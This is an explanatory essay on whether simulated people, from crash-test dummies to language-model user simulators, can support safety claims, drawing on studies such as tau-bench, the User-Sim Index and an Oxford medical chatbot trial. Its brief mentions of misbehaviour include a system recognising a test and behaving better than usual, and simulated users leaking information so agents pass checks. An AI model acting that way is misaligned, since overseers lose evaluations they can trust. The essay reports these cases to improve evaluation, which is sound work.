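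The dummy still represents a very small woman, about 151 cm (4 feet 11 inches) tall and weighing 49 kg, almost exactly the weight of the Hybrid III version. The "05" in its name stands for the 5th percentile. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* wrongly described it as representing the average female in height, weight and body type. The average woman is about 24 kg heavier. NHTSA's 2026 study also found no significant link between height and injury for 86 percent of the injuries it examined. Women's higher injury risk therefore does not seem to be mainly a matter of size, which makes it less likely that the smallest women can represent women in general.

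The headline was also premature, because the new dummy can't enter federal tests until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the agency's 2026 report to Congress describes the work needed for one as unfinished. Engineers had to redesign the chest after rear-seat tests at 56 km/h broke parts and sensors. The new chest survived the same test, and more than 570 further tests raised no concerns about the consistency of the dummies' readings. But researchers were still working on the injury criteria, which turn those readings into risks for people. The auto safety podcast *America needs fat dummies* (September 2026) still described federal tests as relying on the 5-foot-9 male dummy. NHTSA proposed adding THOR's average male version to the regulations in 2023 but hasn't decided on that one either.

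IIHS and some American carmakers do not want the change. IIHS told McMurray and McAvoy in November 2025 that its researchers were "content and confident" with their existing dummies, which had accompanied dramatic improvements in safety. The carmakers worried that the new dummy would exaggerate injuries and make seat belts and airbags look less useful than they are. Some evidence supports caution. When NHTSA compared the male THOR with cadavers, the dummy predicted almost all injuries better than Hybrid III did, but Fortune (2025) reported that a separate IIHS review found it less accurate for chest injuries in frontal crashes. The female version borrows from the male version's chest design, so the criticism may apply to it too, though IIHS would have to test it to know.

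### Two average people in the same seat

Whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury, often happens at low speed and rarely kills anyone, but it can disable people for years. The usual injury scale grades most cases as minor, so studies of moderate and serious injuries largely miss them. Seat makers test for whiplash with BioRID, a dummy with a jointed spine and the build of an average man. Carlsson and colleagues (2021) note in *Dynamic Responses of Female Volunteers* that the average man's height and weight roughly match those of a 90th to 95th percentile woman. Among women, the tests therefore cover only those who are unusually large.

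For *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) chose seats from two cars, the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, that had protected men and women to significantly different degrees in real crashes. They tested an average male and an average female dummy in each seat in rear impacts at 16 km/h. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the results for one poorly predicted the results for the other. The researchers describe this as the first published study to test protection with average models of both sexes and link the results to real injuries.

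The Saab's head restraint moves to support the head in a rear impact, and injury records show that it reduced whiplash more for men than for women. A related preprint, *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies* (Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson, 2026), suggests a reason. In six sled tests with the restraint, the female and male dummies both scored well below the recommended limit of 15 on the standard Neck Injury Criterion, which is based on how differently the head and upper body move. But a second measure, of how the head moved forward relative to the body, was almost twice as high for the female dummy. The restraint may have been pushing the average woman's head forward instead of just catching it.

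If that is right, adding a female dummy would not have been enough. Engineers also needed to measure a movement that isn't covered by the usual criterion, which was developed around the head lagging behind the body. The evidence is thin, because the female dummy was a prototype and Linder and colleagues chose both seats knowing that men and women fared differently in them. A stronger test would include seats that protect both sexes equally, to see whether the dummies' results match there, or would predict real injuries before anyone looked at the records.

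### Heavier, older and pregnant people

More than 40 percent of American adults have a body mass index of 30 or higher, and no dummy in NHTSA's crash tests represents them. The large male Hybrid III weighs 223 pounds, but at 6 feet 2 inches tall it is not obese. It is a scaled-up average man, without the extra abdominal fat that changes where a lap belt sits. NHTSA's 2026 study often found higher injury risk in heavier people, especially in frontal crashes. But one study in GAO's review found that heavier men had fewer serious head injuries than lighter men, while heavier women had no such advantage.

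Age makes a bigger difference than sex. NHTSA estimated in 2013 that the risk of death in a similar crash rises by about 3.1 percent with each year of age. Compounded, this makes a 75-year-old roughly five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old. The agency can adjust an injury risk curve for age without building an elderly dummy, but it can't adjust for types of crashes that nobody tests. Older people's ribs can break in slow collisions, and the star ratings include no frontal test at 25 mph or below. A carmaker may therefore tune its seat belts to protect younger people in faster crashes.

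None of the adult dummies that NHTSA listed in 2022 as in use or in development represents a pregnant woman. Forman and colleagues also excluded women more than three months pregnant from their study, which was one of the main studies that could have exposed the consequences of this omission. Their exclusion makes the omission from the tests harder to notice.

### How the gaps came to light

Researchers found these gaps through outcome data, body measurement and, for whiplash, a second dummy. Outcome data have the most authority because they concern injuries to actual people, but they arrive late. Forman and colleagues needed 18 years of crash data, and NHTSA still can't estimate with much precision how women fare in the newest cars. Even with such data, researchers disagree about causes. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. According to GAO, by 2023 NHTSA had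 known for at least two decades that women and older people faced greater risks.

Body measurements can expose a mismatch before anybody gets hurt. A table of heights and weights is enough to show that neither dummy is close to the average woman on both measures. Seating position is just as easy to check. NHTSA's tests place the small female dummy as far forward as the seat will go and the average-sized male dummy at the midpoint, but a 1998 study found that most people sit in neither position. Measurements can't show which mismatches cause injuries, however. For example, a dummy with inaccurate hips could still predict head injuries correctly.

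With a second dummy, engineers can repeat the same crash in the same seat and change only the body, so the result doesn't depend on whether women drive smaller cars. But someone has to build the second dummy first, and a difference between the two might come from a flaw in either one. In the Saab seat, researchers had reason to take the difference seriously because injury records showed that real women had benefited less from the head restraint than real men.

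## Which safety claims could a simulated human support?

In 2007, John Bowles described personas as crash test dummies for trying out security and privacy scenarios. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, credit him with the idea and propose making the personas interactive. They collected 128 personas from 35 articles, including ordinary users, attackers and security practitioners, and planned to have three language models play them in situations such as receiving a phishing email. This would produce a list of possible weaknesses for experts to review rather than a prediction.

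Their plan includes a check on the personas, each of which has traits, such as risk tolerance, rated from 1 to 5. A language model rates the traits that the simulated person displays, and a formula called cosine similarity compares the two sets of ratings. In crash testing terms, this is closer to certification than to biofidelity, because it compares the simulated person with its specification rather than with a human being. The check is also weak because cosine similarity compares the proportions among the ratings and ignores their size, so a persona written as 1 on every trait and played as 5 on every trait would get a perfect score.

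In *Proxies are a promising and potentially-risky way to test the safety of AI systems* (2024), J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University asked how scientists or communities can say anything general about an AI system's effects if it adjusts differently to different people.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a crash dummy's response, which is fixed and which laboratories certify, a simulator's response depends on a model that its developer may replace within months and on instructions that anyone can rewrite in minutes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested the crash dummy idea by having twelve models answer as the participants in 15 published studies. Rewriting the personas changed whether the simulation reproduced one study's finding that people disclose more when a website links to its privacy policy.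 When the personas described a general attitude to privacy, practically all of the simulated people gave fake information with or without the link. When the personas were tailored to the scenario, all 100 gave fake information without the link but only 21 did with it, close to the human result.

Newer or bigger models are not reliably better simulators. On a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the human studies, GPT-4.1 averaged 50 and the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 61. Evaluators can make a simulator repeatable by saving its instructions and a copy of an open model, but they would still have to find out how it differs from people, and check again whenever they change either one.

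A crash test dummy also comes with an injury risk curve, which converts its measurements into a probability of injury. A simulated user usually has no equivalent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulators as resting on "untested assumptions" about how faithful they are to real behavior. Evaluators lack a way to convert failures with simulated users into failures with real users, and a way to convert a bad reply into a probability of harm.

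The third difference is that a chatbot adapts to its user, while a car barely adapts to its occupant. Some airbags respond to a passenger's weight, but the steel crumples in much the same way whoever is inside. A chatbot's next reply depends on what the user has just written, and the user's next message depends on that reply. If a simulated user is a little too patient at the start, the chatbot may explain more, the user may then ask a better question, and by the tenth message they may have reached a conversation that no real customer would have. An inaccurate simulated user therefore changes the behavior that evaluators are trying to measure, whereas an inaccurate dummy mostly spoils the measurement. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, add that AI systems often adapt to several layers of social context, which a conversation with one simulated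 person is unlikely to include.

One advantage of simulated humans over crash-test dummies is that they are quicker to create. Engineers have spent years on a better small female dummy, while a developer can write a persona for an elderly, pregnant or frightened user in an afternoon. Checking that the persona behaves like such a person is harder than writing it.

### A model driver as a yardstick

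Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a simulated human differently, as a benchmark for its driving software. Its Reference Driver, or ReD, is a computer model of a careful, competent driver, based on the theory that people drive to minimize surprise. Waymo (2026) presents it as an extension of the crash dummy concept from bodies to behavior. The company developed ReD with Delft University of Technology and published the research in *Nature Communications*. During an emergency, ReD updates its predictions of what other road users will do and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Engineers can then compare how ReD and Waymo's software perform in the same emergency.

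ReD represents the driver whom the software replaces, rather than someone the car might hurt, so it serves as a standard for judging the software. A model that drove like the whole population, including drunk and distracted drivers, would be more realistic but a worse standard. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, therefore represented a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. In a set of simulated crashes, Waymo (2022) found that NIEON avoided 62.5 percent and the company's software avoided 75 percent, which left the software with a third fewer crashes than NIEON.

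The benchmark measures only part of safe driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes staying out of a dangerous situation from responding to one, and uses NIEON to judge the response. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) likewise covers emergencies that other road users start. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. But it was drop-off time, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* points out that the car perhaps should have been more cautious to begin with. A model of how fast people react can't settle how cautious the car should have been. Waymo says ReD can also anticipate risks, which may help, but people would still have to agree on how slowly a careful driver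 passes a school at drop-off time. The company has released research code for the model and is seeking consensus with regulators and standards bodies, which is sensible when a developer has designed its own benchmark.

### Four kinds of claim

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI advises policymakers to ask what a company claims about its AI, what it tested, and whether the two match. Whether they match depends heavily on the kind of claim.

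| Claim | What the stand-in has to get right |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | Its messages are ones that a person could send |
| System A is safer than system B | Its errors affect both systems about equally |
| The system fails in this share of conversations | It does each thing about as often as real users do |
| The system is safe for this group | It covers the group's range of behavior and reacts to the system as members would |

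Simulated humans can most easily support the claim that a failure can occur, because even an unusual user is enough if such a user could exist. Believability is therefore about the right standard. For *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), researchers read 100 simulated episodes and judged the user believable in 92 percent of them. Simulated tools have to behave plausibly too. If an agent deletes files because a simulated tool returned an impossible answer, the episode doesn't show a failure that real users would encounter. *HAICOSYSTEM* also simulated the agent's tools, and the researchers found no critical errors in 94 percent of those episodes.

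One harmful reply to a simulated human is enough to show that a chatbot can produce such replies. If it tells a simulated teenager how to hide an eating disorder, a real teenager who typed the same messages might receive the same advice. Finding no failures proves much less. Suppose a chatbot gets through 1,000 simulated conversations without failing and, generously, that they are a random sample of real ones. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent, so the test only just rules out a rate that high at the usual 5 percent threshold. In a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. If the sample isn't random and some real users do something that the simulated ones never do, the test puts no limit on how often the system fails those users. The system may also have recognized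 the test and behaved better than usual.

Neither result shows whether a person would be harmed. The teenager might ignore the advice or already know it, and a long series of replies that each looked harmless might harm a user.

Comparing two systems is more forgiving than estimating how safe either one is, because some errors cancel. Let h_A and h_B be the systems' true failure rates with people, and b_A and b_B the errors that the simulated users introduce. The measured difference is

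(h_A + b_A) − (h_B + b_B) = (h_A − h_B) + (b_A − b_B)

and it is correct whenever the two errors are equal, however large they are. In the pharmacy example, the simulated customers made chatbot A look better than it was but not chatbot C, so the ranking came out wrong.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of the error in simulated survey answers cancels when countries are compared. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it canceled in comparisons. Yet the average error fell only from 20 percentage points for a single country to 17 for a difference between two. More or less of the error may cancel when chatbots are compared instead of countries.

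Evaluators can also check whether a comparison holds across different simulators. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents do better with human participation, found that participation helped with every simulator, even though the simulators interacted with the agent in measurably different ways. The benefit is therefore less likely to have come from a quirk of one simulator. This is weaker evidence that participation by real people would help, since, as Zerhoudi warns, models may agree because they share a mistake.

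Estimating a chatbot's failure rate requires simulated users who behave realistically and appear in the same proportions as real users. VERA-MH includes many high-risk personas, which is reasonable for finding failures, but its average result is not the failure rate among actual users. Reweighting the personas would correct the average only if each type also behaved like its real counterparts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) uses "miscalibration" to mean that simulated results do not reliably predict real ones. It treats this as a separate problem from results that change with the simulator or ignore differences among users.

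The hardest claim to support is that a system is safe for a group, because it concerns failures that nobody saw, among people whose behavior may be poorly recorded. Weidinger and colleagues argue that benchmarks and audits cannot give such assurances for different user groups. Researchers can work toward such a claim in stages. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) propose this for proxies such as a robot vacuum tested in place of a self-driving car. They would compare the vacuum with a robot weed killer and then with the car, and they consider measuring similarity key to the approach. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates vulnerable users in long conversations, suggests checking its findings in similar stages, first with experts playing the same role and then, where ethical, with real conversations. Matias and Price would involve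 people with lived experience in designing such studies and interpreting the data.

### The general case for and against simulation

The broadest defense of simulated people comes from social science. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that five obstacles are real but tractable: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, are too eager to please, produce humanlike answers in unhumanlike ways, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, for instance, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. They respond that models keep improving and that most studies have tried only a fraction of the available remedies, such as giving the model a long interview with the person it will imitate. They consider simulation ready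 for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and think only testing can show what else it can be used for.

Anthis and colleagues' best evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues covering 70 experiments. On an adjusted measure of correlation with the real effects, GPT-4 scored 91 percent and lay forecasters 84 percent. But GPT-4 was forecasting how people would respond, which Anthis and colleagues recommend as a way around models' eagerness to please. A simulated user in a safety test has to play a person instead, so this success may not carry over.

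Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept simulation for exploratory research but reject it as a plain substitute for human participants when researchers want to confirm a hypothesis. They argue that a model's past resemblance to human responses cannot rule out a systematic error in the next study. For example, a model might slightly overestimate charitable giving by one party's supporters and slightly underestimate it by the other's. Its average error could be zero while its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Researchers could trust plain substitution only if they knew that no such error affected their result, and then they would have little need for the simulation. Hullman and colleagues also cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced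 significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues argue that language models generalize to similar strings of words, not to similar meanings, so there is no reason to expect humanlike answers in new situations, which is where researchers want them. People strongly condemned cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" (−2.9) but were roughly neutral when a one-letter change made it "to shave him" (0.5). GPT-4o-mini condemned both almost equally (−3.9 and −3.8). It is a small, old model, and current ones may well distinguish between the two cases. But the argument about new situations doesn't depend on this example, and Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers must validate a model against people for every new application.

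Much of this dispute concerns studies of the simulated people themselves. In a safety test, the chatbot is real and only its user is simulated. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply, evaluators can read it and send the same messages again, so the objections do little to weaken that finding. They fully apply to failure rates and to assurances that the chatbot is safe for a group, because those depend on what real people would have typed.

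## Do simulated users behave like real users?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether simulated users behave like real ones by replacing the simulated customers in an existing benchmark with people. They released the study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in March 2026.

The benchmark was τ-bench, which the example of Mei Davis and her water bottle came from. It covers an airline as well as a shop. The agent has tools and a written policy that the customer can't see, and a program checks the final database. The Carnegie Mellon researchers replaced only the language model that Yao and colleagues had used to play the customer, so they could attribute differences in the results to that change.

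### People in the simulator's place

Researchers recruited 451 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Each participant read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey about the agent. Thirty-one simulators then attempted the same tasks with the same agent.

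The human participants were also playing a part. None of them owned the luggage they were trying to exchange, so the study compares simulated users with people acting as customers, not with real customers. The researchers also kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as well played. When one researcher checked 51 of the judge's verdicts by hand, it had wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 acceptable conversations. If the judge tended to reject people for being careless or erratic, the remaining participants were more careful and consistent than real customers, and the gap between simulated and real users may be wider than the study found.

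### An easy customer

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began with "Sure!", gave both details in a full sentence and regretted that it could not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. The averages show the same habits:

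| Share of customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators generally gave too much information too soon, so the agent seldom had to work out what was missing. A simulator usually has the answer in its instructions, so it lacks the gaps in knowledge that make a real customer unsure. Most of the uncertainty GPT-4o expressed was artificial. When playing a customer with clear instructions, it wrote that it was "crossing my fingers" that an email address would work. Other simulators sounded certain about everything.

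Simulators also leave the agent's mistakes uncorrected. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong trip, and a human participant tersely told it so more than once. When the agent told GPT-4o, which was simulating the user, that a reservation did not seem to be the right one, GPT-4o apologized and asked it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. People sometimes used accusing language, and simulators did so less often.

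The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and 77.8 percent with the easiest general-purpose simulator. It did better with most of these simulators than with people, which the Carnegie Mellon researchers call an "easy mode".

Simulated users also make mistakes in carrying out their instructions. *AURA* (2025) checked 50 airline conversations from τ-bench by hand and found that the simulated customer had departed from its instructions in 11, for instance by contradicting them or omitting details. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, found simulator errors in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline ones. Errors made the task impossible to complete in 12 percent of the retail conversations and 13 percent of the airline ones. The overall error rate was 16 percent in a new telecom setting, where the design gave the customer less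 freedom. An error that makes the task impossible shows up as a failure, but *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated users that take shortcuts, such as disclosing information they should have held back, and so help the agent pass the database check.

### Simulated opinions

Evaluators sometimes ask the simulator to rate the agent as well. To test these ratings, the Carnegie Mellon researchers had models answer the survey about the same conversations that participants had rated. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, rated the agent as more humanlike than participants did, by 55 percent of the rating scale. Its overall score was too high by 18 percent of the scale, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than participants did, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the errors.

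The database check's results also differed from participants' judgments. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those that passed. Some of these differences may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, and others from customers being happy to receive a refund that the policy forbids. To assess safety, evaluators need to know both whether the agent followed the rules and how the customer fared.

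### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combined their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts describe behavior:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, politeness and even the use of dashes.
- Information pattern is how early and how densely the customer supplies details.
- Clarification covers doubt, certainty and questions.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

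Each part averages several measures. If a simulator's figure on a measure is M and the human figure is H, its score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's 1.0 percent of very short messages, against 29.0 percent for people, scores about 7. Its 49.0 percent of polite messages, against 15.3 percent, scores about 48. The other two parts are agreement with people's survey ratings and calibration, which is how closely the agent's success rates match those it achieves with people.

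The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 (59.2) scored below the small, old Claude 3 Haiku (61.8). OpenAI's GPT models were the exception, with the more capable ones generally scoring higher. The ranking was also fairly stable when five of the simulators were tested with a different agent.

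The behavioral scores are cruder than their names suggest. A program looks for words and patterns, so "error reaction" counts an annoyed word whether or not the agent has just made an error. The scores also compare averages, so a hundred identical simulated customers who were each polite in 15 percent of their messages would match a real group with the same average, even if some of the real people were polite far more often than others.

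### Calibration error

An agent's average success rate can be the same with simulated and real users even when the simulation is badly wrong. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. With simulated users, it succeeds on 80 percent of the easy tasks and 40 percent of the hard ones. With real users, it succeeds on 60 percent of each. Both averages are 60 percent, but the agent fails easy tasks twice as often with real users as with simulated ones.

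Calibration error prevents these errors from canceling out. *Lost in Simulation* adapted it to simulated users from a standard measure in machine learning, and that study found an error of 15.1 points for American participants. The formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks at difficulty level b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates at that level with simulated users and with people. In the example, it gives ½ × |80 − 60| + ½ × |40 − 60| = 20 points.

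The Carnegie Mellon researchers sorted tasks into five difficulty levels by the agent's average success across all the simulators. The levels therefore reflect difficulty with simulated customers, and people might find a different set of tasks easy. Errors on tasks within the same level can still cancel out. Groups of people also differed from one another, with a calibration error of 8.1 points, probably in part because each group attempted each task only once and luck affected the outcome.

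Calibration counts for one-sixth of the index, the same as communication style, but it has less influence on the ranking because nearly all the simulators scored between 80 and 92 for it on the index's 100-point scale. Their scores for information pattern ran from 19.5 to 88.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, as low as the human figure, but its index was only 60.3 because it did not write like a customer. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, despite a calibration error of 17.2 points. Claude would still have been the better choice for estimating how often the agent succeeds. The researchers recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

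### Why a good assistant may make a poor user

Prompting a simulator to act more like a person can make some of its behavior less realistic. The Carnegie Mellon researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors. In a trial on 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and it showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. A better prompt might work.

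*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban et al., 2025) attributes simulated users' unrealistic behavior to the way developers train assistants. An assistant learns to give complete, well-organized answers and to go along with the other party. A user has to do nearly the opposite, omitting details, sticking to their own goal and ending the conversation once they have what they came for. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the role of someone who didn't know in only 39 percent of cases, and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another test, the assistant suggested doing something else entirely, and GPT-4o kept to its original goal 71 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both tests.

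Their alternative was UserLM-8b, a small model trained on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. They started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94 percent of the time and was far better at judging when a person would end the conversation. On 65 math and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did.

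Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. It may be, but they did not have real users attempt those tasks, and a confusing user also lowers scores. UserLM-8b conveyed somewhat less of the required information than the other simulators and often added demands that were not in the original task.

The comparison with people on τ-bench supports this doubt. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, and the best of the four specialized models, CoSER-8B, scored 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent at the start of the conversation. It had learned from people pursuing their own aims rather than playing a customer with a detailed brief.

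### Newer simulators

Later studies of newer models still find a gap. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real ChatGPT users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. They had a model describe each user's behavior, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread among them. In coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 (0 means identical), while the closest simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, differed from real users by about 0.25. The gap was roughly twice as large in writing. Most simulators behaved much like one another, so agreement between them is limited evidence about real users.

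The ranking was very different from the one on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 simulators on τ-bench, at 46.9, yet it was among the closest to real users in coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro also went from near the bottom on τ-bench to the top in coding. UserLM-8b was the closest in writing, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Tasks and measures both changed between the studies, so it is hard to say which matters more, but a simulator's score in one setting clearly doesn't establish that it is valid in another.

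*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., November 2026) used 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on their own projects, such as apps and games. These people had real needs, unlike the role-players in the τ-bench study. The simulated users in this study still helped the agents too much. One real user complained that a program for drawing a gunsight on the screen was "just like not updating". GPT-5.6 Terra, playing that user, named the programming mistake and explained how to fix it. It included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. In another case, a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner called the result "perfect" both when the agent delivered the images and when it delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere.

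Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the measures. They spoiled simulated users in ten ways, such as telling them to accept broken work, changing their goal or removing their requirements, and checked whether each measure gave the spoiled versions lower scores. The behavioral index from the τ-bench study detected none of them. It counts features of the customer's language, and a user with the wrong goal can still write messages of the right length. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, but they had designed it with such failures in mind. One of its scores still rose when they cut conversations short, because simulated conversations normally ran longer than real ones and ending them early brought the simulator's averages closer to those of real users.

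None of the six simulators in the comparison was best at everything. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like the real population, but a simulator from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, running on the smaller GPT-5-mini, ranked nine agents most like the ranking based on real users' reactions. SimulatorArena had already agreed strongly with people's rankings in math tutoring and document writing, which *MirrorBench* (2026) describes as two narrow types of task. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar split when they compared newer simulators, including GPT-5.4 Mini, with 483 human conversations on τ-bench tasks. The methods that produced the most humanlike dialogue often weren't the best at reproducing when and how the agent failed.

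### Style or safety?

Some of these differences probably don't matter in many tests. If an agent gives the same refund whether or not a customer writes "please", a simulated customer's extra politeness doesn't affect the result. But this depends on the agent, and chatbots do respond to how people write.

Differences in when users give information are more serious, because a chatbot that fails to ask questions will look safe if its simulated users volunteer everything, as the pharmacy's simulated customers did. Accepting bad work is also serious when the evaluation relies on the user to notice it, because the evaluation will miss the failure if a simulated user calls an unfinished job "perfect".

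A lack of pushback from simulated users can make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. One participant in the τ-bench study demanded to know why the agent couldn't "just waive the fees". Pressure like this could lead an agent to break its policy, and a test with only agreeable customers would miss that failure. But people also object when an agent is about to change the wrong booking. A simulated customer who approves the change lets through an error that a real one might have stopped, which makes the agent look more dangerous.

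None of these comparisons measured harm, so the 14-point gap between the agent's success with people and with the easiest simulator doesn't show a difference in safety. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also caution that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations, where many of the most serious risks lie. Researchers could adapt the method that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used on the measures by changing one habit of the simulated user at a time and counting how often the system under test then does something unsafe. If the count stayed the same when a simulated patient became curt but doubled when the patient withheld a symptom, evaluators would know that simulating withholding accurately matters more than simulating curtness.

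## Do tests with simulated people predict what happens with real people?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a team led from the University of Oxford asked 1,298 UK adults to decide what to do about an illness, most of them with a chatbot's help (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The team then repeated the exercise with simulated patients.

### The Oxford trial

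Three doctors wrote ten cases, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed whether the best course of action was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants each took one or two cases, imagined falling ill at home, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

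When the researchers gave the chatbots the full cases directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, which the chatbots did in 56.3 percent of cases on their own and people using them did in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group would have.

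### Where the information was lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with participants, depending on the model. On average, accuracy had already fallen by about 26 percentage points at this stage, and it fell by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Some of the first loss came from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones case never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, so the chatbots' failure to ask also contributed. Two participants with the brain bleed case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity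 to light. GPT-4o advised the one who also said the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also missed information in the chatbots' replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance. The control group did better on the same question. This makes it less likely that the result is only due to participants not writing down everything they had considered, though some may have done so.

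### Simulated patients in the same trial

In the rerun, GPT-4o played the patient. It was instructed to act as someone with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday words and keep its messages reasonably short. In each conversation, it consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the participants. The rerun included ten conversations for each of the 30 pairs of case and chatbot, or 300 in all.

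| | Chatbots alone | Simulated patients with chatbots | People with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

In choosing a course of action, simulated patients did about as well as the chatbots alone, so the simulation showed essentially no loss from conversation. In identifying conditions, it reproduced roughly half of the loss seen with real people. A developer who ran only the simulation would have noticed that conversation worsens performance but badly underestimated by how much.

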